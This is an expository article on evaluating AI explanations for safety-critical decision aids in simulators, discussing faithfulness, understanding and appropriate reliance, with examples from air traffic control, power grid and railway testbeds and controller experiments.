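# Testing AI explanations in simulators before use in safety-critical work

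## What is tested when an explanation is tested in a simulator

A decision aid is software that recommends an action or assesses a situation but leaves the decision to a person. Developers are building AI decision aids for air traffic control, power grids, nuclear reactors, ships and hospitals. Many also show explanations, meaning information next to a recommendation that conveys why the software gave it. Trying out a new aid on live traffic or a running reactor would be reckless, so developers start in a testbed, which is any artificial environment for building and testing the aid. They usually test its explanations there too. It is harder to establish whether an explanation that works in the testbed will also work in the control room, partly because "works" can mean several things.

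For example, a controller is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, in which two aircraft at the same level are converging. The rules require at least 5 nautical miles between them horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and on their present headings they will soon have neither. The aid gives an advisory, which is a single recommendation, to turn one of them 15 degrees right. Beside the advisory, the display highlights the other aircraft as the reason. The controller must quickly choose whether to accept the advisory or do something else.

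Displays like this exist in Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, which is developing software agents that propose changes of heading or level. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two such agents run a simulated sector. For a chosen aircraft, the screen marked the other traffic that constrained the agent's plan. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a fuller display, on which controllers can replay the detection of a conflict, the agent's choice of strategy and the change of plan.

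In one Bluebird session, the controllers looked at a marked aircraft, saw that the faster aircraft was gaining on the slower one by only 12 knots, and judged the agent far too cautious. Understanding the agent's reason lowered their opinion of it. Procter and colleagues found that an agent can be safe and transparent (it shows the user its reasoning and plans) and still not win controllers' trust if its controlling falls short of their professional standards.

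### Faithful, understood, useful

When an explanation highlights aircraft for a controller, a simulator test could check whether the explanation is faithful, whether the controller understands it, or whether it leads to better decisions.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the advisory. If the software ordered the turn because of a third aircraft, then highlighting the second one is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of their own answers, tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the example, one could run such a test without a controller by moving the highlighted aircraft out of the way and seeing whether the advisory changes.

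Researchers often measure a user's understanding by forward simulation, in which the person sees the explanation and predicts what the AI will do. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, suggests testing the effect on decisions by having people do the task with and without the explanation and seeing whether they do it better or faster with it.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. An explanation can be faithful and well understood, and the decision can still be bad. Suppose the aid really did issue the advisory because of the second aircraft, and the controller fully understands this. But the aid has no weather data, and the new heading leads into a thunderstorm. The controller checks the reason, finds it sound, and accepts the advisory.

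Even a faithful explanation may not lead people to understand the AI. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people an artificial task in which they used a heat map laid over a curve to predict how a simulated AI would classify it. Because the researchers had built the AI's rule, they could set the heat map's overlap with the truth at exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with a perfectly correct heat map, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, which suggests that predicting an AI's output and knowing what it uses are different kinds of understanding.

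For decisions, the usual target is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advisories when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure this, separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). A made-up example shows why the separation matters in safety work. Suppose an aid gives 100 advisories, 90 of them right. Without explanations, a controller accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, for 78 appropriate responses. With explanations, the controller accepts 81 of the right ones but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones, which raises the total to 85. However, the controller now accepts 6 wrong advisories instead of 4, and accepting a wrong advisory can bring two aircraft together. Rejecting a right one may do little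 harm, since the controller can often solve the conflict another way.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations led people to follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the advice was usually right, their decisions became more accurate on average. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the explanations helped, and missed that they also led people to follow wrong advice more often. Pricing used cars is very different from controlling air traffic, so we can infer little about controllers from the size of the effect.

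The test also needs a definition of "right". The Bluebird controllers complained that one agent kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. The steering was safe, but it was poor controlling. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* that an exercise without a collision is not necessarily a success, because controllers are also responsible for lost separation, delays and detours. A testbed that scores only separation would mark the needless steering as right and a controller who rejected it as under-relying on the agent.

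### From a grid to live traffic

The simplest testbeds are grid worlds, flat maps on which an agent moves step by step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) uses one in which a single aircraft flies round a single no-fly zone, so two aircraft can never converge. A microworld adds a human participant. It is a simplified interactive simulation that keeps some features of a job and that people can learn quickly. A microworld for air traffic control might show a dozen aircraft on a plain screen, each turning as soon as the participant clicks on it. This adds traffic and some time pressure, but the participant does not talk to anyone.

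Talking is a large part of an air traffic controller's job. Grzeszczuk and colleagues, writing partly from experience in a control tower, describe narrow-band radio that is prone to interference, pilots with many accents, and a special vocabulary meant to be understood despite both. Medium-fidelity simulators reproduce some of these conditions. AIRHILT (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025), which is built on a video game engine and runs on one workstation, combines noisy radio exchanges, camera views and aircraft positions. In one of its scenarios, a pilot reads back the wrong runway and the tower controller fails to notice.

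A full-scope simulator reproduces all of a specific control room and the behaviour of its plant or system. For tower controllers, this means a live picture outside the windows, a complete console, and "pseudo-pilots", people who fly the simulated aircraft and speak to the controller only by simulated radio. To accept an advisory, the controller has to radio a pseudo-pilot and wait for the readback while other aircraft keep moving, and colleagues can interrupt or disagree.

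A digital twin is hard to place in this order. Engineers build this kind of simulation from a particular real system's data and check it against that data, so its realism lies in the traffic rather than the control room. It can also run without people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites one example, a twin of the UK's en route airspace for training and evaluating AI agents. A shadow trial uses live data but keeps the aid's output from affecting the operation, so that output has consequences only in live use.

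### Fidelity and validity

There are several kinds of fidelity, meaning how closely a simulator matches the operation, so these environments don't fall on a single scale from low to high. In *A Graded Approach to Simulators*, Gideon and Boring (2023), who work on reactor control rooms, distinguish physical fidelity (how far the simulator looks like the real equipment, and how many of its systems it includes) from functional fidelity (how far those systems behave like the real ones). For example, a simulator can include only the turbine controls but reproduce their behavior very realistically. *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* adds sensory fidelity, such as image resolution, and emotional fidelity, such as fear of an accident. For testing explanations, realistic demands on the user probably matter more than realistic scenery, because a driver who is reading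 an explanation has less attention for the traffic.

A simplified simulator can leave out many of the tasks operators do in a full-scope one. *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compares the Rancor Microworld, a simplified reactor simulator from Idaho National Laboratory, with a scheme for recording operators' errors in full-scope simulators. Rancor can support 12 of the scheme's 22 types of task. Four of the missing ten involve instructing or informing others, and Rancor has a single operator. The other six include noticing abnormalities, diagnosing faults and predicting what the plant will do, which are surely among the tasks where an operator would most want an explanation.

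Validity is whether findings in the simulator hold in the real task. A simulator has absolute validity if it yields the same values as the real task, and relative validity if it shows the same direction or ranking of effects but not their sizes. Driving researchers can test validity by having the same people drive on the road and in a simulator. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015) had 24 drivers do this after a placebo and after two doses of dronabinol, a cannabis drug. They measured how much the car weaved within its lane and how long drivers took to react when a car in front changed speed.

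| Average result | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving, road (cm) | 19.58 | 20.99 | 22.05 |
| Weaving, simulator (cm) | 20.27 | 21.13 | 23.27 |
| Reaction delay, road (s) | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Reaction delay, simulator (s) | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

With the same simulator and the same drivers, how well the simulator results matched the road results depended on what the researchers measured. Weaving increased with the dose in both settings, which is relative validity, and the values were close enough that Veldstra and colleagues saw support for absolute validity. But the effect of the lower dose was statistically clear on the road and not in the simulator, so a simulator-only study would have missed it. Reaction delays matched less closely. They were shorter in the simulator throughout, and the dose with the longest delays on the road was not the one with the longest delays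 in the simulator, though with so few drivers this last difference could be noise.

Relative validity is enough for many purposes. For example, a team choosing between two explanation designs only needs to know which one leads controllers to accept fewer wrong advisories. But a regulator who wants to know how many wrong advisories controllers will accept per year needs a simulator that predicts that number accurately.

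A more realistic simulator does not guarantee absolute or relative validity either. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons with on-road driving. About half found absolute or relative validity, a third found neither, and validity had no straightforward relationship with the simulators' fidelity. Even the ranking of error types can differ between simulators. In the full-scope reactor data that Park and colleagues used, operators left out required actions 131 times and took wrong actions 58 times, whereas licensed operators in Rancor left out 16 and took 38 wrong ones. Park and colleagues suspect that a simpler plant gives people less to forget, but they would want more experiments to confirm this.

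### Three levels of evaluation

Much of this goes back to the three levels of evaluation proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as how sparse a model is, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. It costs little and fits best once experiments with people have validated the type of model. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people follow best under severe time pressure. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence but costs the most, because it tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.

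These levels record who took part in a test and what they did, but not what the test established. The Bluebird controllers were real professionals, but they watched the agents and did not have to act on their proposals, so those sessions gave evidence about understanding but little about decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include in the top level experts who do a simpler or partial version of their task. They left open which features a simplified task must keep for its results to hold for the real one.

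A test can easily leave out the user's freedom to ignore the explanation. Forward simulation is a proxy task, meaning that it stands in for the real decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that such tasks force participants to attend to the AI and its explanations. An air traffic controller with two aircraft converging is free not to look at the explanation.

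In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that only 128 (0.7%) included a study with human participants. Studies with professionals are even rarer. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

### Why developers start simple

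There are good reasons for this besides convenience. Full facilities are expensive, and Garib and colleagues note that researchers must book them around controllers' and pilots' limited time, which is impractical for an early idea. Full-scope simulators are also hard to alter. According to Park and colleagues, even testing font sizes or colour codes in one is difficult, whereas Rancor runs on a laptop and students needed about three hours of training to use it.

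The events that matter are also rare. Gideon and Boring point out that if operators make a certain mistake once in 1,000 attempts, researchers might need 1,000 runs to see it once. Researchers could set up conditions that provoke the mistake, but then they would no longer be measuring how often it occurs naturally. Emergencies pose the same problem, and nobody can stage a real near-collision to find out whether a controller reads the highlighted reason.

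Gideon and Boring therefore recommend simple simulators for early design, when developers mostly want qualitative insight, and full-scope ones for final validation. AIRHILT is still at an early stage. Garib and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their simulation and reality, and had not yet run controlled studies with pilots or controllers.

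## Demonstrations in simplified environments

The most basic evidence for an explanation is a demonstration. Developers train an agent in a small artificial world, generate explanations of what it does, and judge whether these make sense, without involving anyone who would use the aid. The single-aircraft grid world mentioned above is a good example because it is small enough to work through in full. Its explanations look sensible, but it is hard to say what they establish.

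### One aircraft and one no-fly zone

Mehmeti and colleagues use a square map, 40 nautical miles on each side. The aircraft starts near the middle of the top edge, at (20,39), and has to leave at the middle of the bottom edge, at (20,0). A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles, centred at (20,20), blocks the direct route. At each step the agent can turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keep its heading. An attempt ends when the aircraft reaches the target, enters the zone, touches the edge of the map or has flown 700 steps.

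The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and receiving numerical rewards. It loses 200 points for entering the zone, 50 for touching the edge, and 2 for every step that takes the aircraft farther from the target. It gains 200 points for leaving the map at exactly the right point and fewer for less accurate exits, for example 160 for an exit four miles to the left.

A neural network called a Deep Q-Network learns from these rewards to estimate a Q-value for each of the three actions. An action's Q-value is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The network has six inputs: the x and y coordinates of the aircraft and of the zone's centre, the aircraft's distance to the target, and its heading.

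The explanation is a saliency map, drawn here as a bar chart with one bar for each input. The height of a bar comes from a gradient:

saliency of an input = size of ∂Q_max / ∂(input)

Q_max is the highest of the three Q-values. The gradient is the rate at which Q_max changes when one input changes slightly and the other five stay the same. For example, if raising the heading by 0.1 degrees raised Q_max by 0.3, the gradient for heading would be 3. Mehmeti and colleagues normalise the gradients so that the bars show relative importance.

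In one sample flight of about 315 steps, the aircraft curves smoothly round the zone and reaches the target. The charts for this flight show that during the first 140 steps, the bars for the zone's coordinates are already substantial and the bar for distance to the target is growing. The zone's bars peak between steps 150 and 200, when the aircraft passes close to the boundary. After step 200 they shrink and the distance bar dominates. The bar for the aircraft's x coordinate also grows, which fits the rewards, since the final bonus depends on the x coordinate at which the aircraft leaves the map.

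Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this sequence as the agent moving its focus from safety to the goal, and the final charts as reflecting "the agent's confidence in its trajectory". But a gradient measures how sensitive the agent's estimate is to an input, and that sensitivity can be high even when the agent is not confident.

The case for the charts is that they look as one would expect for an agent that avoids a zone and then heads for a target. No controller saw them, and they were not put through a functionally grounded evaluation, although software for this exists. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) names Quantus and AI Explainability 360 as two of the few libraries that offer metrics for explanations.

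Mehmeti and colleagues do not discuss the following objections, which come from working through their definitions. A developer could check each one in the same grid world.

### An input that never changes

The study gives the no-fly zone a single position and describes only the heading as random at the start of an attempt. If the zone never moved, the two inputs for its centre were 20 and 20 at every step of training. The agent could then learn to avoid the zone without using those inputs, by learning from the aircraft's own coordinates that flying in the middle of the map is penalised.

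Watching the agent fly cannot settle whether it uses them. Each unit in the first layer of the network multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. Consider only what one of the zone's coordinates, c = 20, contributes together with the bias:

- With weight 0.1 and bias 0, the contribution is 0.1 × 20 + 0 = 2.
- With weight 0 and bias 2, the contribution is 0 × 20 + 2 = 2.

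Two networks that differed only in this way would fly every route identically as long as the zone stayed where it was. But the gradient of the unit's sum with respect to c is 0.1 in one and 0 in the other, so one network could have a tall bar for the zone and the other no bar. Which network training produces depends on factors such as the random initial weights and the learning method. For example, plain gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so with an unscaled input of 20 it would adjust the weight 20 times as much as the bias.

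The peak near the zone could occur even if the agent does not use the coordinates, though it looks like strong evidence that it does. Different units of the network are active in different parts of the map. Close to the zone, a wrong turn soon loses the agent 200 points, so the Q-values probably change steeply there, which requires large weights between the active units and the output. Those weights would enlarge the gradient for all the inputs to these units, including inputs that never change.

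The developers can check this by moving the zone and testing the same agent again. Suppose they put its centre at (12,20) and change the two inputs to match. The zone then covers x coordinates from 7 to 17, and the direct route down the middle is free. An agent that uses the coordinates should fly almost straight to the target, but one that has learned to avoid the middle of the map will swerve around empty airspace. If it usually passes on the low-x side, it may fly into the real zone. In that case, the developers could retrain it with the zone in a different place on every attempt. It would then need the coordinates to avoid the zone, and the bars for them would be more informative.

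This matters in real operations because restricted areas open and close. A controller who saw a tall bar for the no-fly zone would reasonably expect the aid to react when the military activates a different area, but the agent in the study may never have learned to do that.

### Inputs that depend on each other

The distance to the target is not independent information. It follows from the aircraft's coordinates:

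distance = √((x − 20)² + y²)

At the point (26,8), for instance, the distance is √(36 + 64) = 10 miles. The gradient for distance is the rate at which Q_max would change if the distance rose above 10 while the aircraft stayed at (26,8). This is impossible, so the network never trained on such a case, and nothing in training made its output there meaningful.

The height of an input's bar can also depend on whether the network uses a related input instead. On the line straight above the target, x is 20 and the distance equals y. A network that relies on the distance and one that relies on y could fly identically down that line, but the first would have a tall bar for distance and the second a tall bar for y. The distance bar may therefore dominate towards the end of the flight partly because training happened to produce a network that relies on distance.

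To avoid impossible situations, a developer can move the aircraft and recalculate the distance before looking at the new Q-values. For example, moving it from (26,8) to (26,9) changes the distance from 10 to about 10.8. This measures how the estimate depends on the aircraft's position. A controller can also interpret this more easily than separate bars for x, y and distance.

The bars also have different units. A gradient per degree of heading is hard to compare with a gradient per mile of position unless the developers scale the inputs first, and Mehmeti and colleagues do not report whether they did.

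### Why one turn and not another

An air traffic controller who gets an advisory to turn right will often want to know why the aid did not suggest turning left. The saliency charts cannot answer this, because they use only the highest Q-value, whereas the agent's choice depends on how the three values compare. A made-up example shows how far apart these can be:

| Q-values | Turn left | Keep heading | Turn right | Best action |
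|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 99 | 60 | Turn left |
| Input A rises by 1 | 105 | 104 | 65 | Turn left |
| Input B rises by 1 | 100.5 | 101 | 60.5 | Keep heading |

When turning left has the highest value, the gradient of that value is 5 for input A and 0.5 for input B, so the chart would give A a bar ten times as tall. But A raises all three values equally and so has no effect on the decision, while a small change in B reverses it.

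In the grid world, the distance to the target may well behave like input A. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, a bonus of 200 points is worth about 73 from 100 steps away and 121 from 50. A single 5-degree turn makes little difference to these values. The distance bar could therefore dominate the final part of the flight even if distance hardly affected the choice of heading.

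The zone is exactly in the middle of the map, so an aircraft heading straight at it can pass on either side about equally well. If someone asked why it went left, the right answer would be that there was no particular reason, which a saliency chart cannot show.

A better measure is the gradient of the difference between the best and second-best Q-values. Developers can also change the inputs until the agent picks a different action. This gives a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to be different for the advisory to change. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that where transparency is essential, people need to know both what the agent chose and which alternatives could have led to better results. Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add counterfactual explanations to their system.

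### Power grids, railways and busier airspace

They also plan to test it in more realistic traffic. Developers can do that without building their own simulator, because several richer environments are open source. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes three of them. All three are central to AI4REALNET, a project funded by the European Union and Switzerland in which grid, railway and air traffic organisations work with researchers on AI for their control rooms.

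Grid2Op, developed by the French grid operator RTE, simulates a power grid. Researchers have used it in competitions that test, for example, how well agents withstand attacks and cope with more renewable energy. An agent can change how the lines connect or how much the power stations produce. A companion program generates synthetic data on consumption and renewable production over time, which are designed to be realistic.

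Flatland is a simulator for rescheduling trains after something goes wrong, developed by the Swiss and German railways with AI researchers. It represents a railway network as a two-dimensional grid of cells, with rules about which neighbouring cells a train can enter. Time advances in equal steps, and each train takes one action per step. Disruptions are malfunctions that stop a train for several steps. A real dispatcher can also change a train's speed profile or platform, and may not know how long a signal failure will last. The simplification has made Flatland popular. According to a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, Flatland had led to more than 100 papers, and its competitions had drawn over 4,000 submissions.

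BlueSky, an air traffic simulator developed mainly by Delft University of Technology, has existed since 2013. It includes aircraft performance models and a worldwide database of airports and navigation points, and it can use data on 295 types of aircraft. Users normally control the traffic from BlueSky's own screen without talking to a pilot, although researchers can connect stations for pseudo-pilots. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026), a diploma thesis, uses several methods to explain agents in BlueSky-Gym, a version of BlueSky for reinforcement learning. These include saliency maps, heat maps of the agent's actions, and SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributes.

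The figures that Mussi and colleagues give for the three environments show how far they are from the grid world:

| | Mehmeti and colleagues | Grid2Op | Flatland | BlueSky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the observation | 6 | over 4,000 | over 32,000 | over 20,000 |
| Available actions | 3 | over 65,000 discrete, 200 continuous | grows exponentially with the number of trains | depends on the numbers of sectors and flights |

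An explanation method that works with six inputs has to be changed to work with thousands. Nobody can read a chart with 4,000 bars, so the designers have to group the inputs or leave most of them out, and the explanation then partly reflects what they chose to show. Explaining why the agent rejected the alternatives also becomes harder because there are so many of them. Ten trains with only three options each would have 59,049 possible combinations.

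Even these environments leave out much of what makes the real decisions difficult. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) lists difficulties identified with operators from all three fields, including coordination between several organisations, uncertain forecasts, conflicting goals and tight deadlines. For power grids, the paper defines a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:30 and the remedy needs 20 minutes, the operator has to decide by 14:10. An explanation that takes five minutes to study is useless at 14:08. In Flatland, the simulated clock advances only when the trains act, so the trains stay where they are even if an explanation takes an hour to produce and read.

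The task can also differ from the one readers have in mind. AI4REALNET's air traffic scenarios cover dividing airspace into sectors and routing traffic around military areas, which supervisors can often plan an hour or two ahead. An explanation that helps a supervisor compare two sector plans may be far too slow for a controller handling two converging aircraft.

### How AI4REALNET measures explainability

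AI4REALNET intends to test its aids with people. It is linking the environments to InteractiveAI, a screen that shows operators the state of the network, warnings about risks, and suggestions they can adopt. *AINETUS*, a presentation of the software for power grids by project coordinator Bessa, lists an "explainability dashboard" alongside functions that predict when the agent will fail and how uncertain its predictions are. Bessa scheduled releases up to March 2027, when the project ends.

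*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the AI4REALNET project's work up to September 2025, reports an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The project applies the framework in two validation campaigns, according to its *Evaluation and test protocols*. The indicators cover qualities including explainability, robustness, transparency and usability. The project also has protocols for assessing operators' workload, trust and experience of using the AI aid.

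The summary does not define the explainability indicators, so it is unclear whether they measure faithfulness, understanding or better decisions. A trust score would be a poor substitute for any of these, because it can rise while operators accept more wrong advice.

The definitions will matter even more if regulators use them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) proposes that decisions should have to comply with indicators of trustworthiness and that a regulatory authority should validate them. An aid could then pass on explainability because its model is simple. CORDIS, for example, credits the project's combinations of reinforcement learning and decision trees with improving interpretability. Decision trees are easier to inspect than neural networks, but finding out whether dispatchers can use one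 while a delayed train is blocking a junction requires testing it with them.

AI4REALNET already has much of what it needs for a stricter test. It has built "perturbation agents", programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures to test how robust the AI is. The same programs could feed the aid false data so that it gives wrong advisories. Operators would work through these scenarios with and without explanations, and researchers would count how many wrong advisories the operators accept in each case.

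Some of the project's researchers doubt that operators should be shown finished explanations at all. In their 2025 article, Mussi and colleagues write that simple explanations often fall short because they require blind trust, and they would rather let operators explore the system and test their own ideas. The project has built "what-if" displays for this purpose. GridOptions, an aid already in use in a grid control room, presents evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation. However, trying out alternatives takes time that operators don't have when they are close to the deadline for a decision.

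### Explanations written by language models

A language model can describe an agent's behaviour in ordinary sentences, which people can read more easily than bar charts but also believe more easily. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests such explanations in three small game-like worlds: Pacman, a grid in which an agent looks for an object, and a simulated search and rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims underneath.

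Their method does not need access to the agent's program. They observe what the agent does in many situations and train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate it. To explain a move, they follow the tree from its first question to that move and give the language model the list of conditions along the way. If the list contains only conditions about unexplored rooms, for example, the model can infer that the agent is exploring and ignoring the rubble. For comparison, they also gave the model either examples of the agent's past behaviour instead of the list, or no information about its behaviour.

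Small worlds have a real advantage here. Zhang and colleagues had programmed the agents with fixed rules, so they knew the true reason for every move. One kind of agent explored all the rooms before clearing any rubble, and another cleared rubble as soon as it found some. The most revealing moments were those in which both strategies led to the same move now but to different moves next. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each combination of agent and method:

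| Explanations that named the right strategy | Exploring agent | Clearing agent |
|---|---|---|
| With the list from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| With examples of past behaviour | 0% | 60% |
| With no information on behaviour | 0% | 70% |

In the rescue world, GPT-4 assumed by default that an agent would clear rubble and rescue people. Without the decision tree, it gave this reason whether or not it was true. A developer who tested only the clearing agent would have found the explanations right most of the time, even when GPT-4 had no information about what the agent had done. The developer would have needed to test the second agent to see that the explanations were guesses. GPT-4 is an old model, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the test is easy to repeat with any model.

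Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 university students to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with the decision-tree explanations as with none, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on past behaviour. These figures suggest that participants predicted less accurately with explanations based on past behaviour than with no explanation, although Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test that comparison. Participants who saw the two kinds of explanation side by side did not clearly prefer the decision-tree ones. Some liked an explanation as much or more even though they recognised that it did not match the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of some other agent.

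The participants also had to mark false statements in the explanations. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between the statements that were false and those that people marked, but the estimate is so uncertain that the odds ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.3 and 10. Participants may have been very bad at spotting false statements or fairly good at it, so the data are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that people cannot reliably detect facts that the language model has made up. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on a busy controller to catch them.

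A deeper problem is that the decision tree is a separate program that imitates the agent, so explanations based on it may not be faithful to how the agent actually decides. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and that people get by with rough ideas of why other people, or their pets, do things. This defence is reasonable for a robot whose next move someone wants to anticipate, but much weaker for an aid whose occasional errors can kill people. The tree learns from the agent's observed behaviour, so it has few examples of rare situations, the situations in which a controller most needs to know if the aid's reasoning has gone wrong.

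### Finding errors on purpose

Developers of air traffic aids could test explanation methods on agents whose reasons are known in advance. In the grid world, they could remove the zone's coordinates from one agent's inputs and give a second agent a zone that moves on every attempt. The first agent could not use the coordinates, while the second would have to use them to avoid the zone reliably. If a method's explanations did not distinguish the two agents, there would be little reason to try it on busier traffic.

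A method that passed such a test would be useful to developers, who need to find an agent's faults before anyone relies on it. The European aviation regulator EASA, whose guidance Mehmeti and colleagues cite, distinguishes explanations for developers from explanations for the people who use the aid. A demonstration can show that a method runs and expose some of its errors, but only those the developers know to look for. For example, noticing that the Bluebird agent was too cautious required a controller's sense of which closing speeds matter.

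## Simulator experiments with air traffic controllers

Three projects in SESAR, a European research programme for air traffic management, had controllers judge AI advisories in simulators. The projects, MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS, all dealt with conflicts, in which aircraft will lose the required separation unless someone intervenes. The researchers hoped that explanations would help controllers understand and accept the advice, but experienced controllers mostly wanted less explanation than the researchers had prepared. This does not mean that explanations are useless to controllers, because the projects mostly measured whether participants liked or accepted the advisories and collected little evidence on whether participants' decisions were good.

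### MAHALO: matching the controller or explaining the advice

MAHALO compared transparency and conformance as ways of making an aid easier to work with. Conformance is how closely an advisory matches the solution the controller would have chosen. An advisory to turn the first aircraft right has high conformance for a controller who would have done that anyway, but low conformance for one who would have told the second aircraft to climb.

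*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, a paper from the project, names each combination of high or low conformance and high or low transparency. "Peculiar AI" has low conformance and high transparency, so a controller would think, "It's doing a strange thing, but I understand why". Explanations should matter most in this case, since a controller who would have done the same thing as the aid has little reason to ask why.

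An earlier project, MUFASA, had produced evidence for conformance. Its researchers gave 16 controllers advisories that were disguised replays of the controllers' own past solutions. The controllers accepted these more often and responded to them faster than to other advisories, according to Westin, Borst and colleagues, who describe both projects in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

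For MAHALO, Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers but excluded two because of errors in their data. Of the rest, 18 were in Italy, with an average of 21.3 years of experience, and 14 were in Sweden, with an average of 16.5. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts without any aid. The researchers used six scenarios, repeating each one six times and rotating it to make it hard to recognise. Every conflict involved two aircraft at the same level, and every scenario ran for two and a half minutes at twice normal speed.

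Four to six weeks later, the same controllers came back to supervise a software agent. It did the routine work and issued one advisory per run, always a new heading for one of the two aircraft. The advisories came from three models:

- The personal model was meant to reproduce what that particular controller had done.
- The group model was a neural network that learned from all the controllers' solutions, 720 of them in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, where the researchers added the Italian data.
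- The optimal model used reinforcement learning to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, and ignored what controllers prefer.

The researchers also varied the display's transparency across three levels. The lowest level showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram that marked in red the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level added a text explanation, which included the target separation, meaning how close the two aircraft would come if the controller followed the advisory.

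Each controller did 18 runs, one for each combination of three models, three displays and two traffic scenarios. They could accept the advisory, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. After each response, the simulator paused while the controller rated how much they agreed with the advisory, how similar it was to their own solution, and how well they understood it.

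Averaged over all the advisories, the differences in transparency between the three displays had no significant effect on any of the seven measures, which also included workload and response time. The trend was towards somewhat less favourable responses when the display showed more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In one of the Italian scenarios, more transparency raised agreement with advisories from the group model but lowered agreement with those from the personal and optimal models.

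### Why acceptance is a poor measure of an explanation

Westin and colleagues suggest that the clearer displays made it easier to notice an unwelcome advisory. Controllers differ in how much separation they like to leave beyond the required 5 nautical miles. Suppose a controller who usually leaves 10 miles gets an advisory that aims for 7. If the screen shows only a plain line, the advisory may look fine, and the controller accepts it. If the text mentions 7 miles, the controller understands the advisory better, sees the difference at once and changes the heading, so acceptance goes down.

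To examine this, the researchers split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the optimal advisory's target. In one Italian scenario, with the most transparent display, the median change to the advised separation was 0 miles in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the other. The corresponding figures for one of the Swedish scenarios were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

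The other Italian scenario fits the suggestion even better. When controllers saw only the line, those whose preferences were farther from the advisory agreed with it more than the others did. With the full explanation, they agreed with it less than the others did, as one would expect if they had not noticed the mismatch until the display showed it, but this second difference was not statistically significant.

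The evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers thought of this split after seeing how the controllers' separations were distributed. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of site and scenario gave 84 possible comparisons between the groups, and 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about four. The groups were also not very distinct. In one scenario, the closer group was less than 1.0 mile from the advised separation and the other group was more than 1.1 miles from it.

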